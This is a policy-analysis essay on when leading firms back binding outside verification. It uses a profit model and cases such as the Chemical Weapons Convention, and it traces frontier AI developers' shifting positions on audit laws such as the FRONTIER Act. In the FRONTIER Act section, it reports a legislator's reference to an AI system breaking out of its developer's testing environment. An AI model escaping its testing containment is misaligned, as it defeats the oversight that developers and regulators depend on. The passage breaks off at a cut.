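# When leading firms support binding verification of their own industry, and whether frontier AI developers will

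## What binding verification is and when a firm gains from it

Binding verification is a firm's legal duty to let an outside party check its conduct or products, with penalties for refusing or failing the check. Governments impose it on slaughterhouses, drug factories, nuclear reactors and other businesses that can do serious harm before anyone outside notices. Companies mostly fight it because inspections cost money, slow work down and expose things managers would rather keep private.

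Leading firms (established firms with a large share of their market or of their industry's most advanced capacity) have sometimes supported binding verification, though. American chemical manufacturers backed the treaty that bans chemical weapons, although it opened their plants to international inspectors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a bill in the US Congress that would require outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

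### Weaker arrangements with similar names

A voluntary code binds a firm only as long as the firm chooses to stay in it. Timber companies, for instance, hire outside certifiers to back their claims about sustainable forestry. The certifiers may be strict, but a company that dislikes their findings can leave the scheme and keep selling timber.

Disclosure alone makes facts public without anyone having confirmed them. The European Union's emissions trading system includes both disclosure and verification. McAllister (2012), *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, described how each plant writes an annual report of its carbon dioxide emissions (disclosure) and an accredited private firm then checks the report against the plant's own data (verification).

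A product standard sets requirements for a product or discharge but does not determine whether anyone checks compliance. The US Clean Water Act has many standards, yet regulators may visit a plant only once every few years. McAllister cites press reporting that found more than half of polluters were significantly out of compliance, while fewer than three percent of violations led to a fine or other sanction.

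An audit that a firm commissions for itself is the hardest of these to tell from binding verification, because an outsider does examine internal evidence. But the firm sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers grant access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's findings.

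Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more narrowly, to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They use "evaluation" to mean measuring what a system or company is like. A law can require either or both, and the choice matters because a developer whose claims are all true can still have a dangerous model.

### The terms of an inspection

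Two laws that require "independent audits" can differ in almost every other way. The main differences are what the inspector may see, how often the inspector visits, who pays, and what happens after a bad result.

A verifier in the European emissions system has a narrow job, checking one annual report, and gets access to all the data needed to do it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to have much broader access, covering model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice in AI at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.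 The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a law requiring that degree of certainty could not currently achieve it.

California made large emitters of greenhouse gases renew their verification every year or every three years, depending on sector and size. That pace suits a cement kiln, but Brundage and colleagues warn that in AI a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, and that a new release or a serious incident trigger a fresh review.

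Either the government or the firm can pay for verification, and both arrangements have drawbacks. Public inspectors do not depend on the firm for money, but there are rarely enough of them. Of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006, the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000, or just over 1 percent. Under what McAllister calls third-party verification, the firm must hire a private verifier accredited by the government. This adds capacity at some risk to independence. McAllister points out that accountants who worked for the companies they audited contributed to the savings and loan crisis and the collapse of Enron. In Massachusetts, the private consultants who certify that a hazardous waste site is clean also do much of the cleaning.

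Verification is binding only if failing it has consequences. In the European system, the verifier overlooks errors below a threshold of two or five percent, depending on the type of plant, and the public authority keeps the power to punish. The US food safety law of 2011 also puts pressure on the auditor. An auditor who finds a serious risk to public health must tell the government immediately, and one who certifies food that is later linked to an outbreak loses accreditation.

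### The firm's choice

Each of those terms costs the firm something, and the firm has to compare that cost with what would happen otherwise. Suppose a verification rule is before the legislature. Let V be the firm's profit under that rule, S its profit under a stricter rule, N its profit with no rule, and q the probability that the stricter rule comes if this one fails. Failure then leaves the firm with qS + (1 − q)N on average. This is the value of its expected alternative, meaning whatever the firm thinks it will get instead. The firm supports the rule when

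V > qS + (1 − q)N

Suppose a firm's profit is N = 100 with no rule, V = 90 under the proposed inspection rule and S = 60 under a stricter rule, and let q be the probability of the stricter rule if the proposal fails. If the proposal fails, the firm expects 60q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 40q, which is less than 90 when q is above 0.25. So the firm should back inspection if it thinks q is more than one in four, even though inspection would reduce its profit by a tenth. In general, if S < V < N, the threshold for q is (N − V)/(N − S), which is the cost of the proposed rule divided by the cost of the stricter one.

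Small changes in the numbers move that point a long way.

| Situation | V | S | N | Firm supports when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90 | 60 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Inspection becomes cheaper, or compliance earns a limit on damages | 95 | 60 | 100 | 0.125 |
| Uninspected firms lose customers | 90 | 60 | 92 | 0.0625 |
| The stricter rule is much harsher | 90 | 20 | 100 | 0.125 |
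| The rule itself raises the firm's profit | 105 | 60 | 100 | any value |

Most explanations of corporate support are claims about one of these quantities. For example, a government lowers N when it closes its market to uninspected producers, and a scandal raises q. Firms act on their own estimates of these quantities, so a firm that misjudges the politics may fight a rule it should have welcomed, or welcome one it should have fought.

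The inequality shows which side a firm should prefer, but not how hard it should work for that side. At q = 0.5, the firm in the example gains 10 from passage (90 against an expected 80). If lobbying would raise the probability of passage by ten percentage points, it is worth 1 to the firm. If it would cost more than that, the firm will favor passage but not lobby for it. Managers may also care about more than profit, in which case a board that fears its own product will support verification at a lower q than the inequality implies.

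A bigger omission is that a mild rule does not always prevent a strict one. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) describes an example from American health insurance. By 1960 opponents of Medicare, the proposed public insurance for people over 65, could see that some version would eventually pass. The American Medical Association and business groups therefore helped to enact a modest programme of state aid for the poor, hoping to prevent demand for more. Medicare passed anyway five years later. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the stricter rule follows even after the milder one passes. The milder rule is then worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. The tipping point rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so a firm should be more willing to support a rule that it expects to last.

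### When the rule pays for itself

Economists have most studied the case in the last row of the table, where the firm does better with the rule than without it. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's coercive power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler tested this argument on truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, American states set tighter limits where railway hauls were short and trucks competed with trains most directly.

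Stigler's famous line is too strong. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself conceded that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. In his account, the largest firms don't always benefit most, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

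*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) added moral campaigners to the account of why regulation wins support. Yandle had reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, expecting industry to welcome the end of costly rules, and found that some industry representatives were afraid of losing them. The theory is named after laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, bootleggers gain because their legal competitors must shut, and politicians can serve both groups while citing only the moral grounds. Yandle later called the theory "novel but crude", which is fair because almost any popular rule makes money for somebody, so it is easy to find a bootlegger after the fact. A favourite example is DuPont, which came to support limits on the refrigerants it made while it was developing replacements.

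None of this shows that the rule is bad. Sunday closing laws do close bars, even if bootleggers support them for profit. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a similar example from the economist Sam Peltzman, the requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. The requirement may well improve health on balance, but it also favours large companies, which can bear the cost of trials more easily than small innovators can. Conversely, executives who sincerely want safety may endorse an inspection too shallow to find anything. A firm's motive helps predict whether its support will survive a change in its interests, but judging the rule requires looking at what the inspector may see and what follows a failure.

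### Reading a firm's support

A firm's public endorsement can reflect at least four positions. The firm may be asking for a rule that nobody has yet proposed, supporting an existing proposal, accepting a rule it dislikes to avoid a worse one, or praising the principle while working to weaken the rule's text.

The best sign that a firm prefers a rule to no rule is that it asked for the rule when no stricter measure was threatening. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) gives a convincing example, though not one about inspection. Lawsuits over workplace injuries were expensive and unpredictable, and when the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers in 1910, 95 percent favoured automatic compensation. State compensation laws began to spread only that year.

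Support for an existing proposal is much harder to interpret, because sincere and reluctant supporters can issue the same press release. Hacker and Pierson ask whether a position reflects "a genuine preference or reluctant acquiescence", and Broockman answers by tracing how the position changes with circumstances and audiences. In the Medicare case, the 1964 election brought 69 first-term Democrats into the House and made passage close to certain. Opponents then began to back alternatives. The American Medical Association spent nearly $1 million advertising its own plan, and a representative of the manufacturers' association said that industry could strongly support a Republican scheme for voluntary insurance. In the terms of the inequality, q had jumped. The manoeuvre backfired when Congress combined both alternatives with the original bill and passed all three. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting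 industries as climate protagonists*, similarly questions scholars' untested assumption that companies endorsing tradable pollution permits preferred them to the status quo.

Timing is therefore the first thing to check, followed by what the firm's lobbyists ask for in private, but the amendments the firm seeks are probably more telling than either. A developer that endorses independent audits in public and then asks to pick the auditor, narrow the auditor's access or delete the penalties has taken the fourth stance. A request to protect trade secrets, however, may be reasonable if the inspector can still check what the law requires. Spending helps to settle doubtful cases, since a firm that issues one statement supporting a bill but pays for a campaign against it has shown that it cares more about defeating the bill.

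Opposition can also mislead, because, as Broockman notes, a group may withhold support for a measure it likes in order to extract concessions. Approval years later proves little about how firms felt at the start. Hacker and Pierson observe that firms may have given up on repeal or weakened the rule in practice, and that some of the firms the rule hurt may have gone out of business, leaving those it suited to speak for the industry.

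Scholars disagree about how far to take this suspicion. In *Misrepresented Interests*, Peter Swenson argues that scholars of Medicare wrongly dismissed real business support for moderate reform as camouflage and inferred what businesses thought from the official positions of national organisations. He found that businesses were deeply divided. Chapin (2019) agrees and adds that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members.

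Such divisions can arise when inspection costs a smaller member proportionally more. Suppose a large firm has the values from the example, with V = 90, and the smaller member's higher relative cost makes its V 70 on the same scale. The large firm supports the rule at any q above 0.25, and the small one only above 0.75. At q = 0.5 they disagree, and the association's position will depend on who sits on its board and who pays the dues. An association may therefore endorse a rule because a few large members pushed for it, or oppose one that some member would willingly accept.

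## What frontier AI developers have asked governments to require

Some frontier AI developers asked for binding verification before any legislature was close to imposing it. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards, and require independent audits. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed licences for the models and the data centres that run them. Google was less supportive, and told the Commerce Department in June that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own sectors, with a technical agency to advise them.

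Congress was not about to pass anything stricter, so the timing suggests that Altman and Microsoft wanted a rule and were not just trying to prevent a worse one. But a company risks little by requesting a rule that no one is about to grant, so how the companies responded once legislators wrote actual bills is better evidence.

### The retreat from licensing

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether frontier developers would support binding verification. Its final text, in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for Congress, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked legislators to cut back the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that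 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

OpenAI's preference for a federal law amounted to plain opposition, because no such law existed. Anthropic first worked to weaken the bill, then gave the amended version lukewarm support. The concession it sought was large, because an auditor's warning is much less useful if the state has to wait for an accident before acting on it.

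By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for nearly the opposite of a licence. Its submission to the White House proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, along with preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. OpenAI argued that China would gain if state rules slowed American companies down, and its managers may have believed that. But the new administration had made a strict federal rule much less likely, and a company that preferred inspection to no rule could have kept asking for inspection.

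California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require an audit. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists SB 53 among the state measures that OpenAI has supported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This overstates the company's support, since in August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

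### Illinois, Congress and the companies' own plans

Audit requirements returned to frontier safety legislation in the spring of 2026, when the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places its passage in the same few weeks as a White House order on AI security and a new draft bill in Congress. By July, one of the draft's sponsors was listing SB 315 among state "statutes", which suggests that it had become law. An Illinois bill can become law without the governor's signature if the governor does not return it within 60 days.

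OpenAI supported SB 315, according to Lehane, who wants other states to adopt the same safeguards so that Congress can eventually make them national. OpenAI was backing an existing proposal, and its support reverses its argument against SB 1047 that states should stay out. Lehane acknowledges a change of mind on some state bills and attributes it to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Anthropic's general position is that states should keep full authority to legislate until Congress passes a strong law, which would leave SB 315 in force.

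The draft in Congress was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. It ranged from AI literacy to cybersecurity and already provided for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the displaced laws included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of a California law on watermarking. The document said the frontier safety laws of California, New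 York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, also from June, proposed obligations for any developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and question the company about them. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. It could not reveal trade secrets, but it could publish nearly anything else, including complaints about how the developer had behaved during the review.

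Anthropic was less definite about what should follow a bad review. The options it listed included fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. An agency might impose these itself or have to sue for them. Anthropic added that policymakers could begin with a lighter version.

Most of this is a request for a new rule. The timing is less clear evidence of Anthropic's motives than it was in 2023, because by June 2026 the company could see that some federal law was fairly likely. But a company that only wanted to prevent a worse law would be unlikely to suggest that the government randomly assign evaluators to developers in high-stakes cases. It would also be unlikely to reject legal protection for developers that comply, as Anthropic did while a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed legal immunity.

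OpenAI published its Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI in the same month. Lehane describes it as a plan for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI would prefer that Congress, rather than the states, require the assessments, so that one set of standards governs who may assess a model and how assessors protect the information they see. OpenAI is also asking for a rule here, which is a large change from the voluntary partnership of March 2025.

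### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier safety part of their draft as a separate U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes one of the six, Erin Houchin, on an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

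The bill covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company's duties depend on its size, including its affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
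|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit, plus IVO reports at least every six months |

Even developers in the lowest tier have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days to report an incident.

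A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI over three years and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier and never face an audit, however capable its models were. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because passing either test is enough. A conglomerate could easily pass the bill's revenue test, because revenue of any kind counts. The government may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models become cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

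Each large developer writes and publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements for these frameworks. In a yearly compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

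For the largest developers, an IVO also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for a safety inspector because it allows a very useful model to pose more risk than a less useful one, and because two competent assessors could reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

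The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company has no formal chance to soften it first. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to state whether that is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days. This goes part of the way towards Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings expire. Developers that already qualify must hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first IVO able to take a client, so there is no deadline if no applicant earns a licence.

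**Access.** Auditors and IVOs are entitled to access all the records, staff, systems and other information they reasonably need. During the annual audit, developers can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. Security rules for an IVO must be "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on its access.

A developer that refuses access, skips an assessment or breaks its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company just over the upper revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is more than a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it is about 2 percent. Anthropic's framework avoids this disparity by scaling penalties with global revenue.

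The bill sets a clear penalty for refusing inspection but is much vaguer about the consequences of failing one. No clause fines a developer for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary can write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. Unless those regulations require action or the danger is imminent, a developer could receive a report that finds serious problems, reply on time that it disagrees, and keep its model on sale.

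**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the danger is imminent. An IVO that finds such a danger must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must produce adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

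This section of the bill also protects developers. It would bar other federal officials, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that worries about arbitrary treatment by the White House might value that clause highly.

**State law.** The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, external auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI and apply general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. The bill displaces fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it drops that draft's three-year limit.

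Outside groups mostly saw the rewrite as an improvement. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had a full title on whistleblowers. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but does nothing to stop a developer from firing an employee who does so.

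The bill is not law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July thresholds and duties may change. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill dies and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats are set to control both chambers by then, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

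### OpenAI's endorsement and Anthropic's leaked bill

On 9 September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but did not name a federal bill. OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day. Of these, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors.

The federal endorsement came within a week, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News reported that OpenAI supports "parts of" the FRONTIER Act, including the proposal for outside audits, and described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI could still oppose other parts of the bill, possibly including the emergency orders, the fines or the definition of who is covered.

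A month later, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

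The table compares the four plans, using Lehane's description of OpenAI's blueprint and The Next Web's report on the leaked bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint, from Lehane | Anthropic's leaked bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The Under Secretary sets minimum rules; developers write their own frameworks; IVOs propose methods of assessment for approval | Developers write frameworks covering four named risks; an agency may issue guidance | The federal government, through common testing and assessment requirements | Not reported |
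| Who picks the verifier? | The developer, which must choose a licensed IVO for the upper-tier assessment | The developer, though an agency could assign evaluators in high-stakes cases | Federal standards for assessors; no method of selection stated | Not reported; evaluators need no licence |
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | No authority named; shared standards for when to slow or stop | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk |
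| What state law is displaced? | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | None, unless federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Congress adopts the states' common rules; displacement not specified | Some state laws, in wording Anthropic has promised to revise |

The leaked bill's approach to blocking models is consistent with Anthropic's public framework, which offered court enforcement as one option. The gap on licensing is smaller than it looks, because the framework only suggested "exploring" it. The bill's treatment of state law is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. In June Anthropic had opposed any preemption unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework, but the leaked bill would have displaced some state laws in return for federal rules that fell well short of those measures. In The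 Next Web, Anthropic in effect called this a drafting problem, saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

A charitable explanation is that Anthropic wrote what it thought a Republican Congress might pass. That may be true, but a company that praised the principle while working to dilute the rule would also circulate a weaker text in private while a stronger bill was pending. The framework is still good evidence of what Anthropic would accept, though the leaked bill suggests how much of it Anthropic was prepared to trade away.

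### The other companies, and the money

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI, seem not to have done so. Their responses to European rules are easier to compare. The EU's AI Act binds developers that sell in Europe, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that they can follow to show compliance. The code's safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

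The Act applies to a developer whether or not it signs the code, so signing is closer to accepting a rule than to asking for one. Microsoft has the longest record of support in this group, starting with its 2023 request for licences. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, whose signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate"; The Next Web reported that Google and Meta did not sign. Since 2023, Google has tolerated outside evaluation where it must and resisted new state duties, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to preempt state rules on frontier AI. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that would face inspection. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, but his objection to state rules doesn't show what Nvidia thinks of a federal audit.

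A company that is silent on the FRONTIER Act may support or oppose it. If the company would gain slightly from the bill, it can let OpenAI do the lobbying and benefit from the same national standard if the bill passes. If it dislikes the bill, it can let trade associations or political groups oppose it.

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single national framework for AI, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation does not show that OpenAI's endorsement was insincere. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the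 next audit bill may pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's stated support.

Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which back state candidates friendly to the AI industry. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two camps have fought mainly over how much to regulate AI and whether states may do it. A candidate who takes Leading the Future's money could still vote for a federal audit, and Anthropic's donation does not commit anyone to supporting one.

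## Access to markets closed to uninspected producers

Campaign money may help decide whether legislators pass an audit law, but a government with a large market can change what the companies themselves want by barring them from selling there until they have been inspected. Market access here means the ability to sell in such a market.

Closing a market to uninspected producers sharply lowers a firm's profit with no rule (N) only if the market is large and the ban is credible. The importing side must also accept the inspection result; otherwise, the firm pays for the inspection and still cannot sell.

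Suppose a firm would earn 100 with every market open and no inspection, and inspection costs it c. Let s be the share of its profit that comes from the market in question, p the probability that the ban takes effect, and a the probability that the importing government accepts the result. Without inspection the firm expects to lose 100sp. With inspection it expects to lose c plus 100sp(1 − a). It therefore prefers inspection to no rule at all when

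100 × s × p × a > c

Suppose a firm earns a profit of 100, a fifth of it from a market that is 80 percent likely to ban uninspected producers. If the importer is 90 percent likely to accept the inspection result, inspection protects an expected profit of 14.4. The firm should ask for inspection if it costs 10. If acceptance is only 50 percent likely, the expected profit protected falls to 8 and the firm should not ask for it. Because the market's profit is multiplied by both probabilities, even a huge market has no effect if nobody expects a ban.

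An exporter that needs inspection to enter a market could hire an inspector itself. It needs legislation when the importing government trusts only another government's inspectors, as European governments did with American meat in the 1880s, or when a trade ban applies to whole countries, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. It also covers private factories, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's briefing *Important Questions Remain* (1997) gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. President Reagan proposed the treaty in 1984 and President Bush signed it in 1993, but the United States could join only if two-thirds of the Senate agreed.

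In April 1997 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on how the Chemical Weapons Convention would affect business. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, outlined which American facilities it would cover (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

| Category | Chemicals | What brings a facility in | American facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Making or using them | 11 |
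| Schedule 2 | Direct precursors with limited commercial use | Making or using more than 1 ton, for most | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Making, importing or exporting more than 30 tons | About 100 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | Almost all other organic chemicals | Making more than 200 tons, or 30 tons if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

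The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, more than 90 percent of them on a three-page form giving the plant's location and rough output. It expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial sites a year. A routine inspection is scheduled or random and implies no suspicion, while a challenge inspection follows an accusation, in this case by another member country. Companies could negotiate limits on what inspectors saw, an arrangement called managed access.

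The convention's trade restrictions applied to countries that stayed out. The International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and that exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to them require end-use certificates. An American company could not avoid these restrictions by inviting inspectors in on its own, because they depended on whether the United States had joined. American negotiators had themselves insisted on the penalties to put pressure on other countries.

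The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 192 members included Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, led the campaign for ratification. In September 1996 it estimated that the ban on Schedule 2 trade would affect about $600 million of American exports a year. By March 1997 it had cut its estimate to at most $227 million. CMA's president, Frederick Webber, told the committee that the larger figure had included imports as well as exports. The White House Working Group's fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, presented the $600 million simply as sales at risk.

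RPC calculated that $227 million was about 0.38 percent of American chemical exports. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, argued that even this figure was too high. He said more than half of it came from one pesticide, Amiton, which American companies sold mostly to countries that also had not ratified the treaty. Webber did not have the figures to respond.

Webber feared even more that the Schedule 2 ban would be "the tip of the iceberg". Germany had announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members from 29 April, the day the treaty took effect, and Webber thought such barriers could hurt a good part of the industry's $61 billion in exports. "That, in part, is what drives us," he said. Helms doubted that Europeans would obstruct their own American subsidiaries, which made up almost 30 percent of CMA's members.

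Even a fraction of one percent of exports could plausibly outweigh the cost of inspection for the industry as a whole. Sterling Chemicals, which objected in a letter to the committee, put the cost of preparing for an inspection at at least $200,000 to $300,000. Forty inspections a year at $300,000 each would cost $12 million. If exporters made a 10 percent profit on $227 million of sales, they stood to lose about $23 million. Excluding Amiton would make the two sums roughly equal, and neither includes paperwork or stolen secrets.

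The companies that would lose exports were not always those with the most to fear from inspectors. Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made no scheduled chemicals but could face inspection because it produced discrete organic chemicals. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, testified that the declaration was manageable and that an inspection might cost up to $50,000. He worried more that an inspector watching a reactor would learn its temperatures, catalysts and ingredients. Makers of bulk chemicals had fewer secrets to protect, because anyone could license their processes or read about them. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had also run a drug company, had told the committee a week earlier that big companies' skill with bureaucracies was "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones.

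Some opponents feared burdens they were unlikely to bear. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, predicted compliance costs of $500,000 a year, although supporters pointed out that the treaty's rules exempted refineries. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, did not want foreigners in his factory. Biden said that Spears's company would face no inspection at all, which was a slight overstatement because a challenge inspection could reach a site that had never filed a declaration.

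Not all small firms opposed the treaty. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a letter of support from the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, most of whose 260 members were small businesses. Sterling's president signed the letter of objections, but another Sterling executive signed CMA's letter in favour. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

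### Trade or reputation

The threat to exports explains why CMA lobbied so hard in 1997, but it explains much less of the industry's support for the treaty in the years before.

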